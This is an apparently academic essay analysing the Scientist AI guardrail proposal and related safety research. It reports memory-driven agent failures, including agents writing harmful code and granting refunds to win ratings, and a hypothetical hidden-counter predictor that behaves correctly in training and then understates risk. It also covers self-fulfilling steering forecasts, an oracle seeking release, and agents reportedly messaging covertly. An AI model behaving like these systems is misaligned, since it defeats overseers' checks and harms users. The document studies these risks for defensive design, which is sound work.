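The moral questions offered only two answers, so 55.7% is little better than guessing. Mem0 had this effect with the shortest notes of the three systems, about 47 tokens per moral question. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame omissions, because the notes keep the user's claim and drop the context that corrects it. In a variant where the user accepted the assistant's correction, far fewer answers switched to the user's wrong option. With Mem0, the share of originally right answers that switched fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

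Notes from conversations in which the user had been right were just as influential, correcting 72 to 87% of the models' originally wrong answers to moral questions. The models therefore gave the notes far more weight than a single user's opinion deserves, whether or not the opinion was correct. These models only answered questions, so they are closer to predictors than agents are, although their developers did not train them to match a posterior.

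*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the irrelevant-history test. The researchers gave 18 chat models four to 16 remembered facts about a user, then asked questions to which some of those facts were irrelevant. A second language model judged whether the irrelevant facts had influenced the answers. The median failure rate on 200 such cases was 53%, and some of the worst cases were health questions in which facts about the user's education influenced the answers. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail. The study did not include agents.

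### Agents that write their own notes

Training on separate questions also does not constrain what a system writes in its own notes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied such notes in agents, programs in which a language model can save files and use tools. They ran 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks each. In the first chat, a user made a claim over five turns. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three questions in a new chat, so only notes that the agent had saved could carry over.

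In one task, the user insisted that discarding belongings is never correct and asked for a method for keeping everything. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The rate was higher with a saved claim in all 32 combinations of model and program. Mao and colleagues grouped the runs by what the agent chose to save rather than assigning notes at random, so part of the gap may come from claims that a model would have accepted even without a note.

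Newer models did better overall. In Hermes-Agent, answers from GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim about 15% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. But a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate of the newer generations. Failure rates also depended on the surrounding program. GLM-5.1 failed 69.6% of the time in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared the same model with and without memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code. In a third condition, they told the agent to treat the strategies only as references and to decide independently.

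| Condition | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies in the context | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Strategies with the instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies' content from that of the longer prompt. A control with an irrelevant history of the same length would have done so.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past actions and customer feedback for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models made an unsafe choice.

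The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The tests in the first 50 rounds did not detect this problem because the record that caused it did not exist yet.

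Since these notes are text, people can read and correct them. When Mao and colleagues edited the saved notes of a MiniMax model, its failure rate fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. This helped more than correcting the agent in conversation. A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the rate to that of runs without a note. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memory. It also recommends storing as little memory as possible by default and keeping all of it open to review and removal.

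### A predictor that counts its queries

A hidden state cannot be read in this way, and the training loss may place no limit on how the predictor uses it. To see this, let p(query) be the right probability and let the hidden state hold a counter n that starts at 0. The predictor follows this rule:

- if n is less than N, report p(query);
- otherwise, report g(query), where g is any other rule;
- after each query, add 1 to n.

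If the developer resets the counter before every training question, n is always 0 and every training answer is exactly right. The loss is then the lowest possible on every query it covers, because it depends only on answers at the reset state, as derived in the first section.

Suppose N is one million and the rule g reports a tenth of the correct probability of harm. If the developer stops resetting the counter in deployment and the service handles 50,000 queries a day, the guardrail works correctly for 20 days. From day 21, it understates every risk for every user. The errors all start together because the process has access to the number of earlier queries.

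Unlike the predictor that misjudges harm after 1 January 2030, the counting predictor answers every query correctly during training, including those with later dates, so further training with resets would not change it.

Resetting the counter less often helps only if more than N questions pass between resets, because the first N answers after each reset are right. If the developer resets it after every 2N questions, half of the answers follow the other rule and the loss rises. But the developer does not know N, and if they reset after every m questions, training cannot distinguish a correct predictor from a counting predictor whose N is at least m.

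There is no reason to expect training to produce a predictor that counts to a million and then switches rules. Using the counter does not reduce the loss, and a network that ignores it is simpler. Parameters that affect only what happens after the switch do not affect any training answer, so the loss gradient does not move them towards a harmful g. Consequence-invariant training also removes any direct reason to favour one g over another.

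However, the loss does not rule out the counting predictor either. Bengio and colleagues require the posterior to be the only zero-loss predictor, but only among functions from queries to numbers. With a counter, every choice of N and g gives a different zero-loss system, and some are dangerous. Their simpler safety argument, that enough computing power brings the predictor close to the posterior, would then cover only the answers given when the counter is 0. The example does not contradict their theorem, which assumes a stateless predictor, but it matters to developers who add a hidden state.

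These developers would need a new argument that dangerous systems are rare among those with the same loss, and nobody has measured how rare they are. They can avoid the problem by resetting the state before every query in deployment, as in training, or by writing the record into the query, so that the loss can depend on how the predictor uses it. A written log also lets the predictor count the entries. But if training includes logs with N entries, a predictor that changes its answers at that length has a higher loss than the optimum. The increase may be tiny, as with any rare query.

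*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a monitor that predicts an AI system's next behaviour from its past behaviour and compares the prediction with what the system does. Because the counting predictor would give a million ordinary answers first, such a monitor could detect the switch only after it had begun.

### Weights that change during use

A developer can also keep training the predictor during deployment, for example on each day's queries and outcomes. In theory, this is equivalent to giving it a written history. By Bayes' rule, the predictor should report the same probability, P(y | x, h, D), whether it adds the observations h to its dataset D or reads them in the context. In practice, it is hard to see what an update has changed, and the update can affect the answers to every user's later questions. Earlier test results also become unreliable because they come from a version that is no longer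 running.

Continued training on outcomes that the predictor's own answers influenced can also reward those answers for their effects, so the predictor may learn to cause the outcomes it predicts. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow observations made after deployment to be used only in a later training run, as ordinary records in a larger dataset.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen models for a further 200 steps on programming tasks that the models had written themselves, and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although the training data contained no openly harmful content. In a related seven-billion-parameter model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These are general-purpose models that learned from their own tasks, whereas the Scientist AI would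 learn from a fixed dataset, so the results do not show that a posterior-trained predictor would get worse in this way.

### Why a guardrail may need a history

Removing all memory has a cost for safety, because a guardrail that considers one release at a time cannot add up small risks, as the earlier example of fifty releases showed. Over a longer deployment the total can become large. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a one-in-a-million harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the total is 10, and

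log(p / (1 − p)) = −13.8 + 10 = −3.8, so p ≈ 0.02.

The risk has risen from one in a million to about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail's context to include a history of past queries, which helps when answers interact. Suppose someone asks for ten parts of a dangerous procedure in separate queries, and nine of them are useless without the tenth. A guardrail without a history could release all ten, but one with the first nine in its context can detect that the tenth would complete the procedure.

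If the rule stays the same, the history does not stop the 1,000 small increases from adding up. The guardrail's estimates with and without the last answer both include the 999 earlier releases, so their log-odds still differ by only 0.01 and the scaffold releases the answer. To stop the accumulation, either the guardrail must compare the current risk with the risk if the scaffold had released nothing since deployment began, or the scaffold must keep a running total of the increases.

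Researchers who build guardrails for agents have reached similar conclusions. *BraveGuard* (2026) argues that checking actions one at a time misses risks that arise from their combination, and trains its guardrail on complete sequences of actions. On the hardest category of *LatentRiskBench* (2026), access to the history alone helped only slightly. A rule that checked single steps scored 1.00 (lower is better), the same as the undefended baseline. A rule that could see the earlier steps but did not work out their combined effect scored 0.92. GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole sequence, scored 0.39.

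*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that compresses an agent's earlier steps into a hidden state and can hold an action because of accumulated risk. Such a guardrail has the same problem as the counting predictor unless its training includes sequences as long as those in deployment.

### Dividing a risk budget

If designers can establish how the effects of individual releases combine, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe, their limit for the whole deployment, among a limited number of releases, either in fixed shares or through a running budget. They leave resets and changing thresholds to future work.

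The table applies these options to the 1,000 answers above, with A_safe equal to 1.

| Rule | Answers released | Total increase in log-odds | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1 for each answer, no budget | 1,000 | 10 | about 2% |
| Fixed share of 0.001 for each answer | 0 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Running budget of 1 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| Running budget of 1, reset after every 100 answers | 1,000 | 10 | about 2% |

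With fixed shares, the guardrail needs no history, and the scaffold only has to stop after 1,000 releases. The rule wastes much of the budget, because the unused share of a risk-free answer cannot go to other answers. It also requires very precise estimates. Raising the log-odds of a one-in-a-million event by 0.001 raises its probability by only one billionth. A predictor with evenly spaced output values would need about 30 bits per answer to represent that change.

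A running budget uses the allowance more efficiently, since only risky answers use it up. The scaffold adds each estimated increase to a total and withholds any answer that would push the total above A_safe. The predictor never sees the total, so it learns nothing about earlier queries and can remain stateless. But whether an answer is released now depends on earlier queries, so the scaffold may release an answer early in the deployment and withhold the same answer later.

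One user could exhaust a budget that everyone shares. If each user has a separate budget, someone can open ten accounts and get ten times the allowance. Resets also let users exceed the intended allowance, as the last row of the table shows. They are reasonable only if the effect of earlier answers fades, as a conversation's influence on someone's mood might, whereas published instructions for a weapon remain available after a reset.

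The budget also depends on accurate estimates. If the predictor estimates each increase at a tenth of its true size, the scaffold will have recorded a total of 1 after a thousand answers, when the true total is 10. The combined risk may also differ from the sum of the increases from separate answers. A second answer with the same information as the first adds no risk, and the parts of a procedure can raise the risk far more together than separately.

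*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) avoids adding separate shares by setting its threshold on complete sequences of an agent's actions. It combines the risks of single steps with the noisy-or formula, which gives the probability that at least one of several independent causes produces the harm. If each of 20 steps has a risk of 3%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%. The guarantee holds even if actions within a sequence depend on each other, but it assumes future sequences resemble those developers used to set the threshold. An attacker who learns the threshold and adapts to it would violate that assumption.

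When a budget runs out, the scaffold withholds every further answer that would add risk. Bengio and colleagues assume withholding is the cautious choice, and note that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis. The mental-health chatbot is such a case, since earlier conversations could use up the budget and leave a user in a crisis without support.

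## Predictions that change what is asked later

A forecast can change the event it is about. If a bank's customers read that the bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A collision alarm can prevent the accident it predicts, because the driver brakes. Researchers call this performative prediction. It can link the queries of a predictor that has no memory, cache or shared random numbers, because each released forecast changes the world that the next query describes.

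The proof in the first section shows that only the true probability p minimises the expected loss when p is fixed. If p depends on the reported probability q, several reports can be correct.

### A random walk that follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a position on a number line that moves up or down by 1 at every step. Before each step, the predictor reports the probability q that the next move is up, given the current position, and the scaffold releases the forecast. The actual probability of an upward move is then

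- q, if q lies between 1/4 and 3/4,
- 1/4, if q is lower, and
- 3/4, if q is higher.

Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is therefore self-fulfilling. The formula in the paper appears to have its inequality reversed, since as printed a forecast of 3/4 would produce an upward move only a quarter of the time. The paper's statement about self-fulfilling forecasts requires the rule given here.

Suppose an internal agent is trying to move the position from 0 to 10. It forecasts 3/4 when the position is below 10, 1/2 at 10 and 1/4 above 10. Below 10, the position rises by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per step on average, so it takes an average of 20 steps to reach 10. If the predictor always forecast 1/2, the position would reach 10 within 20 steps only about 3% of the time.

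The position then stays near the target. Let π₀ be the long-run share of time spent at the target and πₖ the share spent k units away from it. Over a long run, moves from one distance to the next must be as frequent as moves back, so

π₀ × 1 = π₁ × 3/4, and πₖ × 1/4 = πₖ₊₁ × 3/4 for k ≥ 1.

So π₁ is 4/3 of π₀, and each further share is a third of the one before. The shares add up to 3π₀, which must equal 1, so π₀ = 1/3 and π₁ = 4/9. The position is within one unit of the target 7/9 of the time.

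An auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes finds no error, because moves given a 3/4 chance of going up do so three quarters of the time. The predictor also needs no memory, because the query must state the current position to make sense, and that position summarises how many earlier moves went up and how many went down. A process inside the predictor can therefore learn something about earlier steps from the query, and can coordinate its forecasts across all steps by following one fixed rule.

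Systems that act can use the world in the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had exchanged messages through a shared medium when their operators believed they were isolated. These were agents with tools, not predictors.

### Why scoring realised forecasts rewards steering

Suppose the developer scores released forecasts by log loss against what then happens, with logarithms to base 2, so that the loss is in bits. An honest-looking forecast of 1/2 costs exactly 1 bit per step. A forecast of 3/4 that makes itself true costs on average

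−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Over 1,000 steps, a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 has a total loss of 1,000 bits, while one that always forecasts 3/4 or 1/4 loses about 811, give or take 22. A steering predictor can get this full reduction by forecasting 3/4 even at the target, and it is still within one unit of the target 7/9 of the time. Every pattern of forecasts at 3/4 and 1/4 has the same expected loss, so the score rewards influence without favouring any particular target.

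Whether training responds to this reward depends on the algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts the forecast towards it. The average slope derived in the first section is zero when p equals q, which is true here for every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4, so on average the updates don't move the forecast. But a developer who trains and deploys twenty copies and keeps the one with the lowest realised loss is comparing losses of 811 and 1,000, and will keep a copy that makes the walk more predictable.

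### Krueger's tests of hidden incentives

Before the Scientist AI proposal, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this difference between algorithms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They built two very simple tests in which a learner can improve its future performance by changing the data it will receive.

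In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore make its next question easier by accepting a larger error on the current one.

In the second, the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward at each step.

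| | Defected last time | Cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. The researchers told the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is a failure because the learner gives up current reward to influence its own future.

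They then added an outer loop, a second process that selects or adjusts learners based on their performance. Their main example was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain learners without an outer loop, both tests | Almost always passed |
| Population-based training, both tests | Often failed, especially with many learners and frequent selection |
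| Outer loop that maximises total reward over several steps, second test | Failed |
| The same outer loop over a single step, second test | Passed |
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, with no outer loop, second test | Failed in 3 of 5 runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time |

The failures had two causes. An outer loop that adds up reward over several steps can detect that cooperating now increases later reward. This cannot explain why population-based training also failed when it selected after every step, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier move when selection happens. Their explanation for Q-learning is similar. Its value estimates mix the effect of the current move with that of the previous move, and the two moves are usually the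 same.

Their remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A cooperating learner then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. This reduced the failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation was still as high as 20%.

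It did not work in a larger simulation of a news service, where showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic and affects whether users of that type stay. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can increase such influence but not how much real services have.

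Context swapping would not help with the random walk either. In Krueger's tests, the benefit comes one step later, after the learner has been swapped into another environment. In the walk, a forecast of 3/4 makes its own step more predictable, so the predictor that issued it benefits immediately.

### What a fixed dataset changes

The rule from Bengio and colleagues, described earlier, removes the score that rewards steering by training on a fixed dataset and ignoring the effects of released forecasts. Selecting among the twenty deployed copies would violate this rule even if every copy had learned from fixed data. But the rule covers only what developers do, and customers who move to whichever forecasting service has the best record would apply the same selection.

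The predictor must still be able to predict the effects of forecasts, so the design treats the release of a forecast as an action and trains the predictor on questions of the form "how probable is y if the scaffold releases q?". In the walk, the right answer is 3/4 if the scaffold releases 3/4 and 1/4 if it releases 1/4. If the query does not specify a release, and all releases are equally likely under the prior, the right answer is 1/2. Each question has one right answer, so a predictor at the exact optimum cannot steer the outcome by choosing among answers.

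Someone still has to decide which forecast to release, and the design gives that decision to the scaffold. A released value q should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, the scaffold releases q),

so that it remains correct after people have seen it. In the walk, every value from 1/4 to 3/4 does. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. The choice matters even if nobody intends to steer. A program that tries values from 1 downwards and releases the first that fits would release 3/4 every time, and the position would rise by about 500 units in 1,000 steps.

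Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from releasing it. Suppose drivers brake if an alarm puts the probability of a collision above 0.5, which lowers the actual probability to 0.1, and otherwise drive on, which leaves it at 0.8. Any forecast above 0.5 is then too high, and any forecast of 0.5 or below is too low. The scaffold can release 0.5, the forecast with the smallest discrepancy, or release nothing.

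### Consequence-invariance

At the exact optimum, then, the predictor does not steer, but a real predictor is only close to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want a property that rules out steering in predictors that make errors. LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, describes consequence invariance in plain terms as having no incentive to influence what happens next through one's predictions. The formal definition uses relabellings of possible worlds. A relabelling σ pairs each possible world with another one, subject to two conditions:

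1. The two worlds have the same past.
2. Every event has the same prior probability as the event that σ turns it into.

A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every query, provided the relabelled query is also in the family. The predictor must give the same answer when two futures that the prior cannot tell apart change places.

In the walk, one relabelling reverses all the random bits that determine future moves and replaces every released forecast q with 1 − q. Up becomes down, and a position z becomes −z. The prior does not change, because it treats the bits as fair coin flips and all releases as equally likely. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

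Q(up | z) = Q(down | −z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

An invariant predictor's forecasts at 5 and −5 must add up to 1, and its forecast at 0 must be 1/2. The predictor that steers towards 10 violates both conditions because it forecasts 3/4 at all three positions. If an invariant predictor pulls the position towards 10 from one side, it must pull equally towards −10 from the other.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits, the first being that the symmetry does not prevent a predictor from steering toward a target that the symmetry leaves in place. A predictor that always steers back to 0 forecasts 1/4 when the position is above 0 and 3/4 when it is below. These forecasts add up to 1 as required, so the predictor is invariant and still controls the position.

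The second limit is that the protection's strength depends on how many relabellings exist and whether the query language can express their results. With only the mirror symmetry, an invariant predictor could steer towards 10 from any positive position and towards −10 from any negative one. It would reliably reach one of the two targets, each half the time. In a second example, the position moves on a circle of K points, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting point equally likely. An invariant predictor then cannot tell the points apart, so it cannot steer towards any of them. Bengio and colleagues call the second limit a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Real situations probably have fewer useful symmetries than a circle, since a relabelling must preserve the logic of the whole world. For example, a relabelling that swaps the winner and loser of an election would also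 have to swap everything that depends on who they are.

The definition also depends on the prior. If the prior were already certain that the scaffold would release the steering forecasts, the Bayesian posterior would agree with those forecasts and still count as invariant. The definition doesn't require accuracy, since a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also satisfies it.

Bengio and colleagues do not expect an imperfect predictor to have this symmetry, so they require it only of the training process. Training must be exactly as likely to turn one predictor into another as to turn the relabelled version of the first into the relabelled version of the second. If the initialization is also symmetric, training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers towards 10 as one that steers towards −10. It may still produce either, and the claim that this is improbable depends on the earlier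 argument that dangerous predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is strong and difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read them

An older proposal changes the question instead of the training data. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about an oracle, namely that it seeks reward and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to set it free. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

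1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with zero reward, and people then read the answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from a manipulative answer. With a strictly proper score, its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure, which does not depend on the oracle's output o. If the position in the random walk is equally likely to move up or down when no forecast is published, the oracle's best forecast is 1/2 at every position.

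Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network. If investors see a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, this gives:

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if investors read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer | 6 | 7.8 |
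| 10.5, the forecast that remains correct after release | 6 | 10.5 |

The network's error fell to zero in erasure events but not when investors saw the forecast, so the obvious objection to the design is that its answer is wrong about the world in which people use it. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks about future dangers wants to know what will happen without precautions, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that such forecasts should prevent what they predict. An investor who wants to know the actual profit needs the figure 10.5, but a program that looks for self-consistent forecasts publishes a figure that its own publication has inflated by 75%.

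The Scientist AI can answer both kinds of question. Asking what happens if the scaffold releases nothing corresponds to the counterfactual oracle's question. The guardrail already makes this comparison when it estimates the harm of a release.

Another difficulty is that the erasures must be real and informative. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment even when they never see the answer. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so at an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 100,000 questions. Two later designs start from the same idea. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not, and only the unread copy affects the reward. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures occur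 only in the system's planning model of the world, so the design depends on how well that model describes a world without the answer.

Asking the same question again can undo the protection. If one oracle's answer is erased and people put the question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which they read the second's reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure, but this rule would be hard to enforce if several companies sold forecasts on the same subject.

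They also consider an oracle whose answers people always read, but which must choose from a short list believed to be safe. This protection can fail when users combine answers. If five-bit messages are safe, two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer could together produce one of 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous. They therefore require users to determine the first oracle's reward and shut it down before starting the second.

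### Predictors that compete

Some forecasts concern choices that people have yet to make. Suppose a company can launch product A, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and would earn 100, or product B, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and would earn 40. A is worth 50 on average and B 36. The company scores its predictor by log loss on the product it launches. Accurate forecasts lead it to launch A, which gives the predictor an expected loss of 1 bit. If the predictor instead puts A's chance of success at 0.2, the company launches B, so the false forecast about A is never tested and the expected loss is only 0.47 bits.

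*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, so that one gains exactly what the others lose. Two honest predictors each expect a score of zero whichever product the company launches, so neither has a reason to influence the choice. Now suppose the company acts on the more optimistic of the two reports about each product. Product A's true chance of success is 0.5, which one predictor reports honestly while the other reports 0.2. The company launches A, and the dishonest predictor has an expected loss of 1.32 bits against the honest one's 1, so it expects to score −0.32. The paper proves that such competition lets a decision maker obtain honest forecasts and always take the best action, and that no scoring rule without this zero-sum structure can do so.

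Its experiments use a simple artificial environment. Models trained in competition did not learn to influence outcomes, even where this would have made them more accurate. In models that had already learned to influence outcomes, competition removed the behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did.

The argument assumes that if one predictor does not report the truth, a rival will. Two copies of the same network would both put A's chance of success at 0.2 and both score zero, and the company would launch B. *Joint Scoring Rules* extends its results to decision makers who sometimes choose at random. These random choices give predictors another reason to be honest about options that people would otherwise reject. Two identical copies would still score zero, but the company would occasionally launch A and could see that it succeeds more often than the copies forecast.

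## Training on two questions at once

The competing predictors in the previous section answer one question at a time. Scoring each answer separately constrains the answers but not how they relate. A developer can fix this directly by scoring one predictor on two outcomes together, so that the loss depends on their joint probability.

### Two coins with the same forecast

Suppose a predictor knows that one coin is fair and that another always lands on the same side, but not which side. The right probability of heads on a single toss is 0.5 for either coin. The right probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other.

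Let θ be a coin's chance of heads. For a given θ the tosses are independent, so two heads have probability θ². A predictor that does not know θ must average over its possible values, which gives E[θ] for one head and E[θ²] for two. If it wrongly treated the tosses as independent, it would report (E[θ])² for two heads. The difference is

E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ),

the variance of the unknown bias. It is 0 for the fair coin and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for the one-sided coin. For a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, it is 0.04, so two heads have probability 0.29.

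Log loss on single tosses is 1 bit for both coins, even if the predictor mistakes the one-sided coin for a fair one. On two tosses of the one-sided coin, that mistake costs 2 bits instead of 1. The loss on a pair also splits into two ordinary losses:

−log P(y₁, y₂ | x) = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁).

Scoring a pair is therefore the same as scoring one question and then a second question whose context contains the recorded outcome of the first. Bengio and colleagues expect that a real predictor will never be perfectly consistent, so its answers about y₁, y₂ and both together may contradict each other.

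### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

*From Predictions to Decisions* shows why accurate single forecasts can lead to bad choices. In one example, a service recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. The table shows the probability that the user enjoys each film.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
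| Type B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A service that ranks films by their individual forecasts recommends films 3 and 4, and the user dislikes both about 13% of the time. Films 1 and 2 have lower forecasts, but the user almost certainly enjoys one of them.

In another example, a player chooses repeatedly among ten slot machines. Nine pay out half the time, and the tenth either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The forecast for a single play is 0.5 on every machine. A player who knows the joint distribution tries the tenth machine once, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches to another, earning 0.75 per round on average after the first. A player who has only the single-play forecasts can't tell which machine is worth testing.

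Let d be the average excess log loss of a joint forecast over the exact posterior, with natural logarithms. The paper also proves that using the forecast instead of the exact posterior lowers expected reward by at most √(2d), if the decision's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the outcomes in that forecast. With an excess of 0.005, the loss in expected reward is at most 0.1. If a developer scores pairs, the guarantee covers only decisions about pairs.

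### Predicting a second answer after seeing the first

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned the coin calculation into a training method:

1. The developer collects two independent answers to each question, for example by asking two people to label the same image.
2. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then the second answer with the first in view. Log loss scores the pair.
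3. After training, a program asks the model for the probability of an answer y. It then asks again, this time stating that the other person answered y.

The gain from looking is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y after seeing y) − p(y)).

Since p(y) × p(y after seeing y) is the probability that both people answer y, V is the variance derived above. For heads, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 with the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the one-sided coin. The title compares the model to a student who copies from a neighbour, because copying doesn't help someone who already knows how the answers are distributed.

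A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, 70% of the questions to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 turn out "yes". Such a model can still be wrong about individual questions. If half the coins in a bag always land heads and the other half always land tails, a forecast of 0.5 for every coin is calibrated but wrong about every coin. Second-order calibration also requires the model to correctly estimate how much the true probabilities vary among the questions it cannot tell apart. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs of answers is also second-order calibrated, and vice versa.

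For such a model, the average squared error of its probabilities equals the average V. The true probability can differ from the forecast by √(V/β) or more on at most a share β of questions. Among questions where the model reports 0.5 with a V of 0.0005, at least 95% have a true probability between 0.4 and 0.6. This holds across many questions, so it does not guarantee that the true probability for any particular question is in that range. For yes/no questions, the researchers can also correct a badly calibrated model's intervals with a separate set of paired answers.

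### What the experiments found

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict how often people chose each label. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. The two numbers should match.

| Method | Reported / actual, standard | Reported / actual, harder |
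|---|---|---|
| Pair training, better of two versions | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.153 / 0.150 |
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
| Network with a random index | 0.015 / 0.071 | 0.087 / 0.163 |

The error of the eight networks almost tripled on the harder images, but their reported variance stayed the same.

In a second experiment, a language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. The researchers measured its confidence in a statement y as p(y) / p(y after seeing y). For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, confidence was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.09 for a statement that the digit was seven. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average confidence. This bound usually held, but some confidence values exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed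 statements had values around 10,000.

In the third experiment, a model imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake and knew which patch was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by confidence rejected paths across the lake and kept the safe route around it, although the training data contained no accidents.

### Work since 2024

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from two answers to any number k. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast for every X-ray in a group. This could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. One doctor's label per scan cannot distinguish these cases, but two doctors' labels can, because in the second case the doctors always agree. With k answers per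 question, the developer can estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, so two answers give only the mean and the variance.

The need for repeated answers is a serious limitation because some events, such as a patient's illness, have only one outcome. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair training to numerical predictions and proves that one real answer per question is not enough. With only one, pair training can estimate the total uncertainty but cannot separate chance from ignorance without assumptions about how the answers arise. In the Scientist AI, these assumptions come from the prior. For example, whether a river floods this week is observed only once, and the causal models in the prior determine what that outcome implies about next week. The quality of the joint forecast therefore depends on the prior and the data.

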